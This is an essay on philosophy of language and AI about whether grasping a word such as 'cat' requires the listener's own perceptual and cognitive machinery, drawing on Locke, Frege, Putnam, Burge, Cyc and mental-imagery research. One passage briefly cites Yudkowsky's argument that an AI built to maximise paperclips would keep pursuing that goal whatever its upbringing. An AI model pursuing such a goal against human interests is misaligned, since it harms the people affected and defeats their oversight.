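# Does understanding a shared concept require the listener's own perceptual and cognitive machinery?

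## What a word conveys and what the listener supplies

The English word "cat" is a single syllable, but someone who hears it can usually picture a cat, tell one from a fox or a small dog, conclude that it has whiskers and eats meat, and hold out a hand to it or shut the kitchen door. The listener supplies the knowledge needed to do this, having learned part of it from what other people said and part from seeing cats and living with them. Philosophers of language have argued for more than three centuries about how much comes from each source, and psychologists and AI researchers have since joined them. They disagree about how much of understanding words can convey, how much the listener must already have, and whether that includes human eyes, a human body or a human kind of mind.

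Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, gives an example in the essay *Feel the Meaning*, on the site Read the Sequences. A friend says "Oh, look, a butterfly". About a second later, the hearer is ready to look where the friend is pointing and recognise a certain visual pattern there, and would be surprised to see a wolf. Yudkowsky calls language a "partial thought transfer ability". He argues that people go from sound to concept so quickly that they do not notice the step, and the meaning feels to them like a property of the word itself. His account is not based on an experiment, but it may explain why the listener's contribution is easy to overlook.

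### Propositions and the capacities that interpret them

"The cat is on the mat" expresses a proposition, which is something true or false that one person can state and another can accept. A caller can convey it by telephone to someone who has never seen the cat or the mat, and that person can pass it on unchanged. A concept is what a thinker uses to think about a kind of thing across many different thoughts. We use the same concept of a cat to think that the cat is on the mat, that cats dislike baths and that no cat is a dog. To get from the sentence to the thought, a listener draws on perception, movement, memory and reasoning. Together these capacities are the listener's interpreting machinery, whether or not they are biological.

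A listener's perceptual and cognitive machinery can produce a scene that differs from what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* gives the example "There are three pencils in Anna's mug". Most people who imagine the scene add the detail that the pencils are upright, yet the sentence would be just as true if they were lying flat. Conversely, "The man stood on the corner" and "The man waited on the corner" may call up the same scene, although one could be true and the other false.

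A correct statement of what a word applies to does not give anyone the ability to apply it. Semanticists often write the meaning of a noun as a condition: for any x, "cat" applies to x if and only if x is a cat. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who does not know what cats are. Gasparri observes in *Lexical Meaning in Truth-Conditional Semantics* that such a rule does not explain how to tell cats from everything else, though knowing how to do so seems to be an essential part of grasping the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with "man". The English statement that "man" applies to men can never inform an English speaker, but the same statement in French can inform a French reader who has little English, because that reader already knows how to use the word *homme*. Both versions express the same proposition, and how much a reader learns from it depends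 on what the reader already knew.

Listeners often have to help work out which proposition a speaker has expressed, so the division between what words convey and what listeners supply is not sharp. The philosophers Charles Travis and John Searle drew attention to sentences like "There is milk in the fridge". At breakfast, people count it true if there is a carton in the fridge and false if there is only a patch of spilt milk on a tray. When they are cleaning the kitchen, they judge the other way round. Contextualists conclude that words and grammar alone often fail to fix a complete proposition, so the listener must fill it in from background knowledge. Their opponents reply that the sentence is literally true in both cases, and that the difference lies in what the speaker meant by saying it. On either account, a listener deciding whether to buy milk has to add something the words did not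 convey.

### Private ideas and public senses

At the end of the seventeenth century, John Locke placed almost all of meaning inside the individual mind in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*. He wrote that words stand for "nothing but the ideas in the mind of him that uses them". For Locke, ideas come originally from the senses or from the mind's awareness of its own workings. A parrot can learn to make the sounds of words but has no language, because its sounds are not signs of ideas. He thought people sometimes talk like parrots too, since they learn many words before they have the ideas that go with them.

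Locke's main example is "gold". A child who has noticed only the bright yellow colour applies the word to that colour and so calls part of a peacock's tail gold. A better observer adds great weight to the idea, another adds that the metal melts, and another that it can be hammered into shape. All of them use the word correctly by their own standards, but each can apply it only to their own idea. Communication succeeds when the sound excites in the hearer the same idea that the speaker attached to it. With familiar words this happens almost as readily as if the object itself were acting on the senses. But no speaker can force this, and when the hearer's idea differs, Locke says, the speaker has not spoken intelligibly.

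That standard is demanding. If the child means only a colour and the metalworker means a heavy, fusible, malleable substance, they are not disagreeing about the peacock, which seems wrong. Paul Guyer, quoted on this passage in Hauptli's *Locke's Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (2015), makes a distinction that would save part of Locke's view. Perhaps nobody can use words meaningfully without having ideas, but it does not follow that people are talking *about* their ideas. Normally they are talking about things.

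The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic answer to views like Locke's in *On Sense and Reference* (1892), although his immediate opponents were contemporary logicians who treated logic as a branch of psychology. He distinguished the thing a word refers to from the word's sense, which is the way the word presents that thing, and distinguished both from the ideas the word calls up. A painter, a rider and a zoologist will probably connect different ideas with "Bucephalus", the name of Alexander the Great's horse. Frege compared the situation to looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon is like the reference. The image inside the telescope is like the sense, because it shows the Moon from only one standpoint but several observers can use it. The image on each observer's retina is like the idea, because nobody else can have it.

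For example, one listener may picture a tabby asleep on a chair and another a black cat on a wall, but both grasp the same thought when told that cats are mammals. They can also disagree about whether it is true, which they could not do if each were reporting a private picture.

But Hilary Putnam pointed out in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that Frege's argument counts only against identifying a concept with a particular item in one person's mind. Two people can be in the same *kind* of psychological state, and grasping a sense is presumably a psychological state. So even if senses are entirely public, the question of what a mind needs to grasp one remains open.

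### Inference, recognition and experience

In *On the Structure of Lexical Competence* (1995), the philosopher Diego Marconi divided the ability to use a word into inferential competence, which is knowledge of how words relate to other words, and referential competence, which is knowledge of how words relate to the world through perception. A person uses inferential competence when they hear that Tibbles is a cat and conclude that Tibbles is an animal and not a dog. They use referential competence when they look out of the window and correctly answer the question "Is there a cat in the garden?"

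Most speakers have some of each, in different proportions for different words. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Marconi co-wrote contrasts a zoologist who has read everything about manatees with someone who has spent a lifetime among them. The zoologist can draw far more conclusions from the word, but the other person may be better at spotting the animal. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) observes that a person can even know something of what "aardvark" means without being able to point to one.

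Medical evidence supports distinguishing referential abilities, such as naming objects on sight, from inferential ones, such as reasoning with words. From the mid-1970s, neuropsychologists described many patients with brain damage who had trouble naming what they saw but still more or less understood how words relate to each other. The opposite pattern is rarer. In 1976 Kenneth Heilman and colleagues reported on a stroke patient who failed every task that required inference from words but could name 23 of 25 common objects on sight. In a later study of 61 patients with lesions affecting language, David Kemmerer and colleagues found 14 whose referential abilities had survived better than their inferential ones. These cases are good evidence that the two abilities can fail separately, but weaker evidence that they depend on two distinct systems in the brain. According to the same encyclopedia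 entry, the results may not extend to reference in general, and the brain-imaging findings are limited and inconclusive.

Neither competence is the same as phenomenal knowledge, which is knowing what an experience is like, such as how it feels when a cat settles on one's lap and purrs. A vet with a lifelong allergy who has only handled cats while wearing gloves and a mask might diagnose their illnesses and tell the breeds apart at a glance without knowing how that feels. The mental picture that many people form on hearing "cat" is also distinct, since some people understand the word without forming one.

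### Relying on other people's knowledge

Speakers constantly use words without being able to explain or check what they apply to. They defer to others who know more about where a word applies, while still using it with its public meaning. Locke noticed that people give their words a "secret reference" to the ideas in other minds and to things as they really are, and he considered it a perversion of language to make words stand for anything beyond one's own ideas. In the 1970s, two American philosophers made this deference central to their accounts of meaning.

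Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. To rule out a hidden difference in his psychology as the explanation, he imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost identical to ours on which the two words are switched. A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Putnam lives there and has the same thoughts, but when he says "elm" he means beech. The speaker's psychological state alone therefore cannot determine what the word applies to.

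Putnam's explanation was a "division of linguistic labor". Many people want their wedding rings to be gold, but few can test for it, and the rest can rely on those few. The community as a whole thus has a test that most of its members could not carry out. Putnam allows that people could hardly use "elm" or "aluminum" if no one could recognise the tree or the metal. Deference lets individuals use a word without referential competence only if others in the community have it.

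Each speaker must also know some minimum about a word. Putnam imagines a man who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. There would not be much point in discussing tigers with him. To count as having acquired a word, a speaker must know its stereotype, the community's conventional idea of a typical example, which for tigers includes stripes. The stereotype can be wrong about particular animals, such as albino tigers. The required minimum also varies. English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards but not elms from beeches, whereas Putnam imagines a tribe that would say anyone who confused the two trees did not know the words.

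Putnam conflates two requirements here that Marconi separates. One is knowing a proposition, such as that tigers are striped, which one person can tell another. The other is having a skill, such as distinguishing a tiger from a leopard. Whether a speaker who cannot see falls short of the minimum depends on which one the community requires.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the argument from the meanings of words to the contents of thoughts. He describes a patient with many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. The patient also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might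 be wrong with his thigh.

Next Burge supposes that the same man has the same bodily history, pains and mental images, and the same words running through his mind, but lives in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that in that community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, because none of his words means arthritis. The contents of his thoughts are different even though everything inside him is the same.

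The patient accepts that he was mistaken instead of telling the doctor that he was using the word in another sense. This is a difficulty for a critic who answers that he had his own concept all along, one that covered thighs, and was right by that standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, philosophers commonly rejected Burge's thesis at first, but few denied it by the early twenty-first century. This probably overstates the agreement. Marconi criticised the social version of the thesis, and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that "reference", as philosophers use it, is a technical term about which ordinary speakers have no intuitions.

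If Burge is right, a person can think about arthritis while partly misunderstanding what it is. Whether listeners have a concept is then a different question from how much they can do with it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) considers what a speaker must do to defer to the linguistic community. On the strict version it describes, the speaker must reflect on that community and on reference itself. On a thinner version, which the paper treats as more plausible, the speaker need only intend the word to refer to whatever its history in the community has settled.

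### Four claims about what understanding requires

The claim that understanding a word takes more than the word itself may mean any of four things. The most modest version is that understanding takes some interpreting machinery. A dictionary contains a definition of "cat" but does not understand it. *On Travelling Concepts* (Stokhof 2025) treats understanding as an ability that comes in degrees and can have more than one kind of physical basis. Stokhof's watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill and should stay in bed. He says the watch does not understand, because it responds on cue but cannot work out what the situation requires. People who disagree about this version mostly disagree about how much machinery is enough.

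A much stronger claim is that a concept requires the sense through which people usually meet its objects, such as sight for "red", hearing for "loud", and perhaps sight and touch together for "cat". Many current versions descend from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 theory, which equates having a concept with being able to simulate a kind of thing perceptually, using memory traces of earlier perception. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers the opposite possibility, a "pure thinker" with no senses. He separates this issue from objections to machine thought based on biology, communicative intentions or consciousness. The claim about the senses is also closely related to the grounding problem, which asks how a symbol connects with what it stands for other than through more symbols.

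Others hold that the machinery must resemble a human's. This requirement is separate from having the relevant sense, and a listener could meet one without the other. A robot that found cats by sonar would have a sense for them, though one quite unlike human sight. A person blind from birth lacks sight but has a human brain, body and upbringing. Stokhof takes the moderate position that the material does not matter, but that anything that understands must be able to act in sufficiently similar ways, and that for humans the body shapes which actions have any point. Most of the argument is about how similar is similar enough.

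Finally, some hold that understanding requires conscious experience. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes this assumption to Searle and sets it aside for separate treatment. It also differs from the claim that understanding requires senses. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel imagines Zoe, who has the experience of thinking but no sensory experience, and Chalmers is sympathetic to Kriegel's argument that the experience of thinking exists. The experience of Burge's patient stays fixed while the content of his thoughts changes, so experience alone cannot determine what someone is thinking about, though it might still be necessary for thinking about anything.

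Each of the following cases removes different parts of the listener's usual machinery, so they test these claims separately. A program that holds only labels has almost no machinery for interpreting them. People who form no mental images lack one kind of inner experience but can still see. People born blind lack a sense and little else. The imaginary scientist who has never seen colour knows every fact about it but hasn't experienced it. A reader with nothing but text can't connect the words to the things they refer to. Neural networks that learn from one another raise the question of whether two systems must be built alike for knowledge to pass between them. Language models trained only on text are harder to draw conclusions from than any of these, because they lack eyes, a human brain and perhaps experience. If such a model fails to understand a word, we can't tell from the failure alone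 which of these it needed.

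## The word "apple" in a program that has only labels

A semantic network stores knowledge in a computer as labelled items joined by labelled links. Yudkowsky gives a very small one in his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, also on the site Read the Sequences:

```
(apple is-a fruit)
(fruit is-a food)
(fruit is-a plant)
```

Each line corresponds to a statement one person could make to another, and a child who learned all three would learn something about apples. A program that stores these lines has no senses, no body and no memory of encountering an apple.

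### What the network can derive

The three lines do nothing until a programmer adds a rule for using them. The usual rule is that if x is-a y, and y is-a z, then x is-a z. With this rule the program can derive "apple is-a food" and "apple is-a plant", which nobody typed in. If the programmer adds the fact that plants have cells and a rule that whatever is true of a kind is true of the kinds below it, the program will correctly answer that apples have cells.

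In Marconi's terms, the program has a little inferential competence but no referential competence, since it can do nothing with a photograph of an apple. It also cannot work out whether an apple would fit in a coat pocket or roll off a sloping table. Someone could enter those facts too, but there is no obvious end to the list.

A person has to check even the program's inferences. Suppose someone enters (Tibbles is-a cat) and (cat is-a species). Both look harmless, but the rule then yields the false conclusion (Tibbles is-a species). English speakers use "is a" for several relations and tell them apart without noticing, but the program has one link for all of them. According to Ireson-Paine's outline, the computer scientist Drew McDermott devoted three pages of a 1976 critique of AI to the abuse of "is a".

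### McDermott's renaming test

McDermott's larger complaint was that AI programmers of the time gave their procedures and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He called these names "wishful mnemonics", because they described what the programmer hoped the code would do. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his warning that such a programmer may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott said the programmer should instead call the main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it carries out some part of understanding.

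He proposed the same treatment for semantic networks. In the programming language Lisp, a gensym is a symbol that the computer makes up on the spot and that means nothing to anybody. McDermott's example, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Truly Part of You*, is a network that represents happiness as a state of mind. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, what remains is IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". With every item renamed, the apple network becomes:

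```
(G1 is-a G2)
(G2 is-a G3)
(G2 is-a G4)
```

The program still derives that G1 is-a G3 and that G1 is-a G4, because the rule never depended on how the labels were spelled. But a reader can no longer tell that the lines are about apples, since they would fit sparrows, birds, animals and vertebrates equally well. Yudkowsky remarks that once you delete the suggestive English names, you can't recover them from what remains.

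With a larger network of propositions, perhaps only one interpretation would fit. A reader commenting at Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, compared the problem to code-breaking, where the "unicity distance" is the length a coded message must reach before only one reading fits it. "The G1757 is in relation G1758 to the G1759" could mean that the cat is on the mat or that the dog is under the sofa. But a big enough network would contain many propositions about G1757, perhaps including one about the shape of its pupils, which would rule out dogs. The meaning of "pupils" would have to be fixed in the same way, by further propositions about eyes and light.

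This is a good reply to the claim that renamed symbols can never be about anything in particular, but it is less help to the program, because the interpreter in the comment compares the network with what they already know about cats and dogs. The commenter adds that even with perfect knowledge of the world, this comparison might take enormous computing power. Even if only one interpretation fits the network, the network may still be unable to pick out a cat.

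In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over Cyc, a large collection of common-sense statements that Douglas Lenat's team had entered by hand. Yudkowsky wanted to test what Cyc could still do if its English names were replaced with gensyms. He said that IBM's chess program Deep Blue would still work, and that Cyc might still be able to count, but that the rest was "bogus". Hanson answered that replacing every word a person speaks or hears with a random symbol would also destroy that person's ability to converse, so the test was a poor measure of the knowledge behind conversation. He was right about conversation, but a person with a scrambled vocabulary could still find an apple in the kitchen and eat it, and Deep Blue would still win at chess. The test is useful for showing how much of a system's apparent ability remains when no English speaker is reading the labels.

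In the essay where he quotes McDermott, Yudkowsky suggests that people test their own knowledge by asking whether they could regenerate it if someone deleted it. A program that merely stores "seven plus six equals thirteen" cannot recover the sum until a human types it in again. Someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log can recognise another beaver whatever people call it, whereas someone who has only heard facts about "beavers" may not. This would be a very strict standard for having a concept, since Putnam would fail it for both "elm" and "beech".

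The habit that McDermott criticised has outlived semantic networks. Mitchell extends his complaint to AI benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to measure. A high score on a test called "reading" or "natural-language understanding" is then reported in headlines as machines reading or understanding better than people. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They accept that the terms are often useful, but think the assumptions behind them may narrow what researchers try.

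### The detached lever

Yudkowsky named his fallacy after an old television episode he had only heard about. The heroes steer around asteroids, while the aliens' ships dematerialise and fly through them. When the heroes capture an alien ship, their captain pries off the lever that makes it dematerialise and takes it to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In Yudkowsky's view, programmers who type "apple" into a knowledge base and expect it to mean something are repeating the captain's mistake.

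He starts with readers who understand the word. They have seen, held, bought, sliced and tasted apples. They can recognise a new apple from an unfamiliar angle, and their brains store the movements for handling one. A writer can activate all of this by typing five characters, because the reader has a "strongly similar version" of the writer's own machinery.

Yudkowsky then explains why people overlook the machinery. They notice the word "apple" because they hear it only sometimes, but their ability to recognise apples is constant, and most of them don't know which part of the brain it depends on. Because only the word varies, it seems to produce the understanding by itself. He concludes that when the word is typed into a system without the machinery, "the text is just a lever".

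Cases in which brain damage has removed parts of the machinery strengthen the argument. Many of these patients still heard the same words as everyone else, but the words no longer had all the effects on them that they once had.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, since even the apple network can derive that apples are food. It is also unclear how many people ever committed the fallacy. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) ended by calling most AI workers "responsible people who are aware of the pitfalls of a difficult field". In a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson thought Lenat's team would probably agree that words have hidden machinery behind them.

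Yudkowsky does not think the machinery has to be biological. He is "reasonably confident" that if carbon can do it, silicon can too. Somebody could study the aliens' engine and eventually build another, but taking the lever alone would not give them a working engine. His argument therefore supports the modest claim that understanding takes *some* interpreting machinery. The similarity between human brains explains why a short word is enough between two people, but it does not follow that a listener built differently could never understand the word.

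Yudkowsky then applies the argument to raising an AI. People had often suggested to him that an AI would turn out kind if it had nice parents and a kindly but occasionally strict upbringing. He answers with evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a fur coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a coat, because it must also sense the cold and respond by growing fur. Someone who sees only the cold and the coat may think the cold alone produces the coat. Similarly, children who grow up among a mixture of pseudo-languages end up speaking a creole, which has a real grammar, so they must be contributing some of the grammar themselves. A lizard sent to college would not learn as a human does, because it lacks the machinery to respond to the teaching.

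On this view, kind parents succeed with a human child because evolution has equipped the child to respond to kindness. An AI designed to maximise paperclips would still maximise them after a loving childhood. Yudkowsky thinks it would be easier to program unconditional niceness than niceness that depends on a good upbringing. This is persuasive as far as it goes, since an upbringing only works on a mind that can respond to it. But he also says that in an AI the response "would have to be explicitly programmed", which is a further assumption about how people build AI.

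### Three bytes and a picture

In another essay, *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles*, Yudkowsky makes an argument that needs almost no facts about brains. He says the word "apple" is 5 bytes, and drawing an apple from scratch would take more data than that.

The word "cat" takes 3 bytes in ASCII, a standard code for English text that uses one byte per letter. A colour picture 256 pixels wide and 256 pixels high has 65,536 pixels. Without compression, each pixel takes three bytes, one each for red, green and blue, so the picture takes 196,608 bytes, or 65,536 times as many as the word. If compression reduced the picture to a tenth of that size, it would still take more than 6,500 times as many bytes as the word.

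Three bytes are 24 bits, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible 3-byte messages. A listener who always responds to a given message with the same picture can produce at most that many pictures from them, out of 2^1,572,864 possible pictures of this size. If a listener hears "cat" and sketches a tabby with a folded left ear, the ear and nearly everything else in the sketch came from the listener rather than the word.

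A listener therefore needs a decoder, something that turns a short signal into a much larger result. Yudkowsky compares a word to a pointer, an instruction such as "look in memory area 1387540". A pointer can be short because the data is already stored elsewhere, so it is useless on a computer that keeps different data at that address.

Very little about the decoder follows from the argument. A program could store one photograph of a cat and display it whenever someone types "cat". It would turn 3 bytes into 196,608, but hardly anyone would say that it understands the word. The program is not human, and the photograph is not innate, since somebody copied it onto the disk. The output need not be visual either. It could be a recording of a purr or a long list of facts about cats, and the arithmetic would work the same way for any output much larger than 3 bytes. Whether words produce mental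 images in people is a separate question, and some people report never having them.

The size argument is also consistent with the listener having learned all the missing data from earlier sentences, without looking at cats. It limits what a *single word* can convey, and people hear a great many words. At one number a second, a speaker could read out a whole picture, with one number for each colour of each pixel, in a little under 55 hours. Most children hear language for far longer than that.

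Yudkowsky's other example rules out the simplest decoder, one that stores a picture for each phrase. He imagines being told that a hotel's lamps have triangular lightbulbs. The phrase first made him picture a sharp-edged pyramid, then the same shape with smooth edges, and then a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle. This is one person's introspection, but most people can make some sense of a phrase like "green dog" without having met one. A thousand adjectives and a thousand nouns make a million pairs, and storing one picture of this size for each would take about 197 gigabytes. A decoder that handles new combinations is much more likely to build them from parts. Image generators now do this with machinery that is neither human nor innate, although they learned from pictures.

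### Content and architecture

If listeners have to bring so much with them, it matters whether they bring mostly a few general mechanisms or a huge number of particular things they have learned. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed this question in a 2011 public debate at the trading firm Jane Street, which was mainly about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson suggested that they disagreed partly because he cared more about content and Yudkowsky more about architecture. He used "architecture" to mean a structure that would let a mind grow well given some senses or access to the internet, and "content" to mean what fills a mind, including its knowledge, routines and strategies.

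Hanson compared a brain to New York City, which is powerful because it has so much in it. The city's streets and pipes have plenty of flaws, but few people would move to a better-designed city in the desert. He thought machines were far behind humans and would stay behind "unless there's some way it can inherit what we have". Since he counted routines and strategies as content, machines would have to inherit more than propositions. Someone can tell you that New York has a subway without teaching you to find your way around it.

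Yudkowsky replied that people underrate architecture because every ally or competitor they have met had essentially the same one. He gave a genetic reason for the similarity. Suppose some complex mental machinery requires ten genes, and each gene is present in half the population. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in 1,024 will have all ten. So evolution cannot build complex machinery that only half the members of a species have. People therefore have the same machinery, except those with brain damage or genetic deficits.

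He used chimpanzees as his example of what happens when the architecture differs. They have almost exactly the same brain areas as humans, though some are smaller, and they have skills that humans lack, such as drawing ants out of an anthill with a branch. But they don't do better than humans in any branch of science. He also mentioned Kanzi, an ape raised in human surroundings, who picked up things researchers were trying to teach his mother but did not go on to do science.

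Hanson granted that something important had happened to humans, and thought the obvious candidate was language, which let people pass on what they learned. After that, he said, most of humanity's advantage came from the content people had accumulated. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete a group of people who were given better brains and left alone in a forest. He also suspected that chimpanzees' main handicap was social, because they are unwilling to do what they are told.

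The genetic argument supports Yudkowsky's claim that words work between people because people are built alike, but it doesn't establish whether a listener built differently could acquire the same content. Chimpanzees show that living around speakers is not enough, but they differ from humans in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters. The distinction between content and architecture also became blurred. Hanson said he would call most of what fills a head "content" where Yudkowsky might call it "architecture", and that a million little pieces of architecture are a kind of content. The ability to recognise apples fits both descriptions, because a child learns it and then uses it to learn more.

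Yudkowsky, too, expected machines to take a great deal from people. In his scenario, a team has a few key insights and builds an AI, which then absorbs a lot of information from the internet because it can understand what it finds there. The two men disagreed about how much a machine would need before it could start reading for itself.

### Cyc and its thirty million assertions

Since 1984, Douglas Lenat had been working on one answer, which was to have people write common-sense knowledge into a program called Cyc by hand until it knew enough to ask questions, read and learn on its own. His earlier program, Eurisko, searched for its own new rules of thumb. According to Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias, Lenat concluded from it that people overrate architecture, and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. In 1993 he and R. V. Guha wrote that content was the bottleneck and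 that "someone has to bite the Content bullet".

Yudkowsky thought this could not work. He told Hanson in 2008 that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, and that a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already do many things nobody can train a chimpanzee to do, and that answering encyclopaedia questions might be the weak ability most likely to lead to stronger ones.

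Marcello, also commenting at Overcoming Bias, questioned whether Cyc's entries were knowledge at all. A dollar bill stops being money on an island where nobody has seen one, because it is money only if people will trade things for it. Likewise, he argued, a string of symbols is knowledge only if some agent can use it to get more of what it wants. Cyc's entries could then be knowledge for the people who wrote them but not for Cyc.

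Hanson replied that AIs that could use Cyc should arrive well before AIs that could use random human writing, because Cyc was more structured and easier for a program to parse. Another commenter asked whether an AI might ignore Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Language models later did roughly that, learning from ordinary text in bulk without using Cyc first. Hanson had also said that if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge. A commenter pointed out that in about fifteen years none had done so.

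Cyc found some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a company called Lucid was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was supposed to return suitable candidates with the reasoning behind each choice. The job suits a program with only inferential competence because the doctors who read the answer already know what a patient is.

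Cyc never became the independent learner that Lenat had predicted. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, or nearly seven dollars per rule. Writing two years after Lenat's death in 2023, Liu judged that the project had failed and that there was still no evidence of general intelligence. But Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat 1950-2023*, quotes a researcher who had used Cyc's representations for decades and considered them still the most expressive available.

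Cyc's failure is fairly good evidence that hand-entered propositions and rules of logic, at least up to thirty million of them, are not enough to make a program able to read. It is weaker evidence about what was missing, because Cyc lacked more than one thing. It had no senses and did little except draw conclusions and ask questions, and Yudkowsky complained that it also lacked probabilistic reasoning. A defender could still say that thirty million was too few. The company's secrecy, which Liu also criticises, makes it harder for outsiders to judge.

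### Machinery built from text

Lenat, Hanson and Yudkowsky all expected a machine to need a good deal before it could read, but they disagreed about what. Lenat wanted to supply what it needed as hand-written content, while Yudkowsky expected it to come from insights into how minds work. On both views, ordinary text would become useful only once a machine could understand it.

A language model reverses this order, because a training program builds the machinery from text, which Yudkowsky treated as a lever. The model begins as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. The training program runs it on an enormous amount of text and adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions of what comes next. Nobody enters the statement that an apple is a fruit. Sentences about apples change the numbers, and the model uses the changed numbers to process later sentences about apples.

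His point about upbringing still partly holds. Engineers have to supply the training program and the network's layout, and the text would have no effect without them. But the program and layout are general and contain nothing about apples. Engineers also don't write the model's responses line by line, so he was wrong to assume that someone would have to program them explicitly.

McDermott's renaming is already part of how such a model works. The model receives text as a series of numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and the number for "apple" is no more like an apple than G1073 is like a state of mind. Suggestive names help only its users, who see its answers in English and can read more meaning into the word "apple" than it has in the model.

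## People who form no mental images

When Yudkowsky imagined a triangular lightbulb, he noticed that he had smoothed its edges before he had put anything into words. In his essay on Read the Sequences, he treats this as an example of how words work in general. He compares concepts to paintbrushes and argues that a speaker who says "green dog" uses the listener's brushes to "literally draw" a little green dog in the listener's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see.

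A few people in every hundred cannot picture a cat, yet they talk about cats much as everyone else does. If understanding a word depends on mental images, they should have trouble with the word "cat". The idea that it does is much older than brain science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* describes a long dominant tradition in which images play a crucial part in all thinking and connect language to what it is about.

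### Rotating an image or checking a description

Yudkowsky recalls a debate over whether people have mental images or only an active "chair" label in the brain, and he finds the second view silly. Some behaviourists held a similar view, and John B. Watson, who founded behaviourism, questioned whether mental images existed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an experience that resembles seeing from a picture-like representation in the brain that causes it. Hardly anyone now denies the experience, but the psychologists Stephen Kosslyn and Zenon Pylyshyn argued about the representation from the 1970s onwards, and that dispute has never quite ended.

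The most famous evidence came from Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler in 1971. *Effects of Stimulus Type and Strategy on Mental Rotation Network* recounts that they showed people two three-dimensional objects at different orientations and asked whether the objects were identical or mirror images. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees between the objects, as one would expect if they turned an image of one object at a steady speed until it lined up with the other. Yudkowsky argues that this result is hard to explain if people were only checking features in a description, because a description doesn't get longer when the object turns further.

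Kosslyn argued that the representation works like a picture. Each part of it stands for a part of the object, and parts that are far apart on the object are far apart in the representation. In one of his experiments, people memorised a map of an island and then shifted their attention between places on the remembered map. Longer distances took more time, which fits a picture-like representation better than a proposition such as "the hut is north of the well", because the proposition contains no distance to cross.

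Pylyshyn replied that descriptions could produce the same times if people also used tacit knowledge, meaning what they know about how things behave but may not be able to state. People asked to imagine looking across an island will try to reproduce what would happen if they really looked, so they take more time over longer distances because they know that really looking would. Similarly, an actor pretending that an empty suitcase is heavy moves slowly. When Pylyshyn's participants instead imagined a light going out at one place and coming on at another, distance made no difference to the time they took.

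This explanation works less well for Shepard and Metzler's experiment, where people only had to compare two shapes. Pylyshyn suggested that people in that experiment compare the shapes piece by piece. He found that the apparent speed of rotation changed with the difficulty of the comparison, which would be odd if people were rotating a whole image.

Yudkowsky thinks brain scans have since settled the matter, because researchers can "neuroimage the little pictures". According to a review by Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, seeing an object and imagining it do produce similar enough patterns in the early visual cortex that researchers can use one to identify the other. But some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, can still form images. Similar patterns also don't establish that the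 brain uses either of them the way a viewer uses a picture.

### What a picture leaves open

Even if Kosslyn was right about the brain, a picture would not be enough to give "cat" its meaning. George Berkeley raised one difficulty in 1710. Locke had written that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once", and Berkeley said he could form no such idea. Any triangle he pictured had a particular shape. Similarly, a pictured cat tends to be curled up or standing, tabby or black, though the word covers them all.

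One answer is that mental images can be vague, so someone can picture a striped cat without a definite number of stripes. But an image vague enough to fit every cat would probably also fit some small foxes. Berkeley's own solution was that a particular triangle can stand for all triangles if the thinker ignores what is peculiar to it. A proof about a right-angled triangle holds for the others as long as it never uses the right angle. On this account, the generality comes from how the thinker uses the image, since someone thinking only about right-angled triangles could have the same image.

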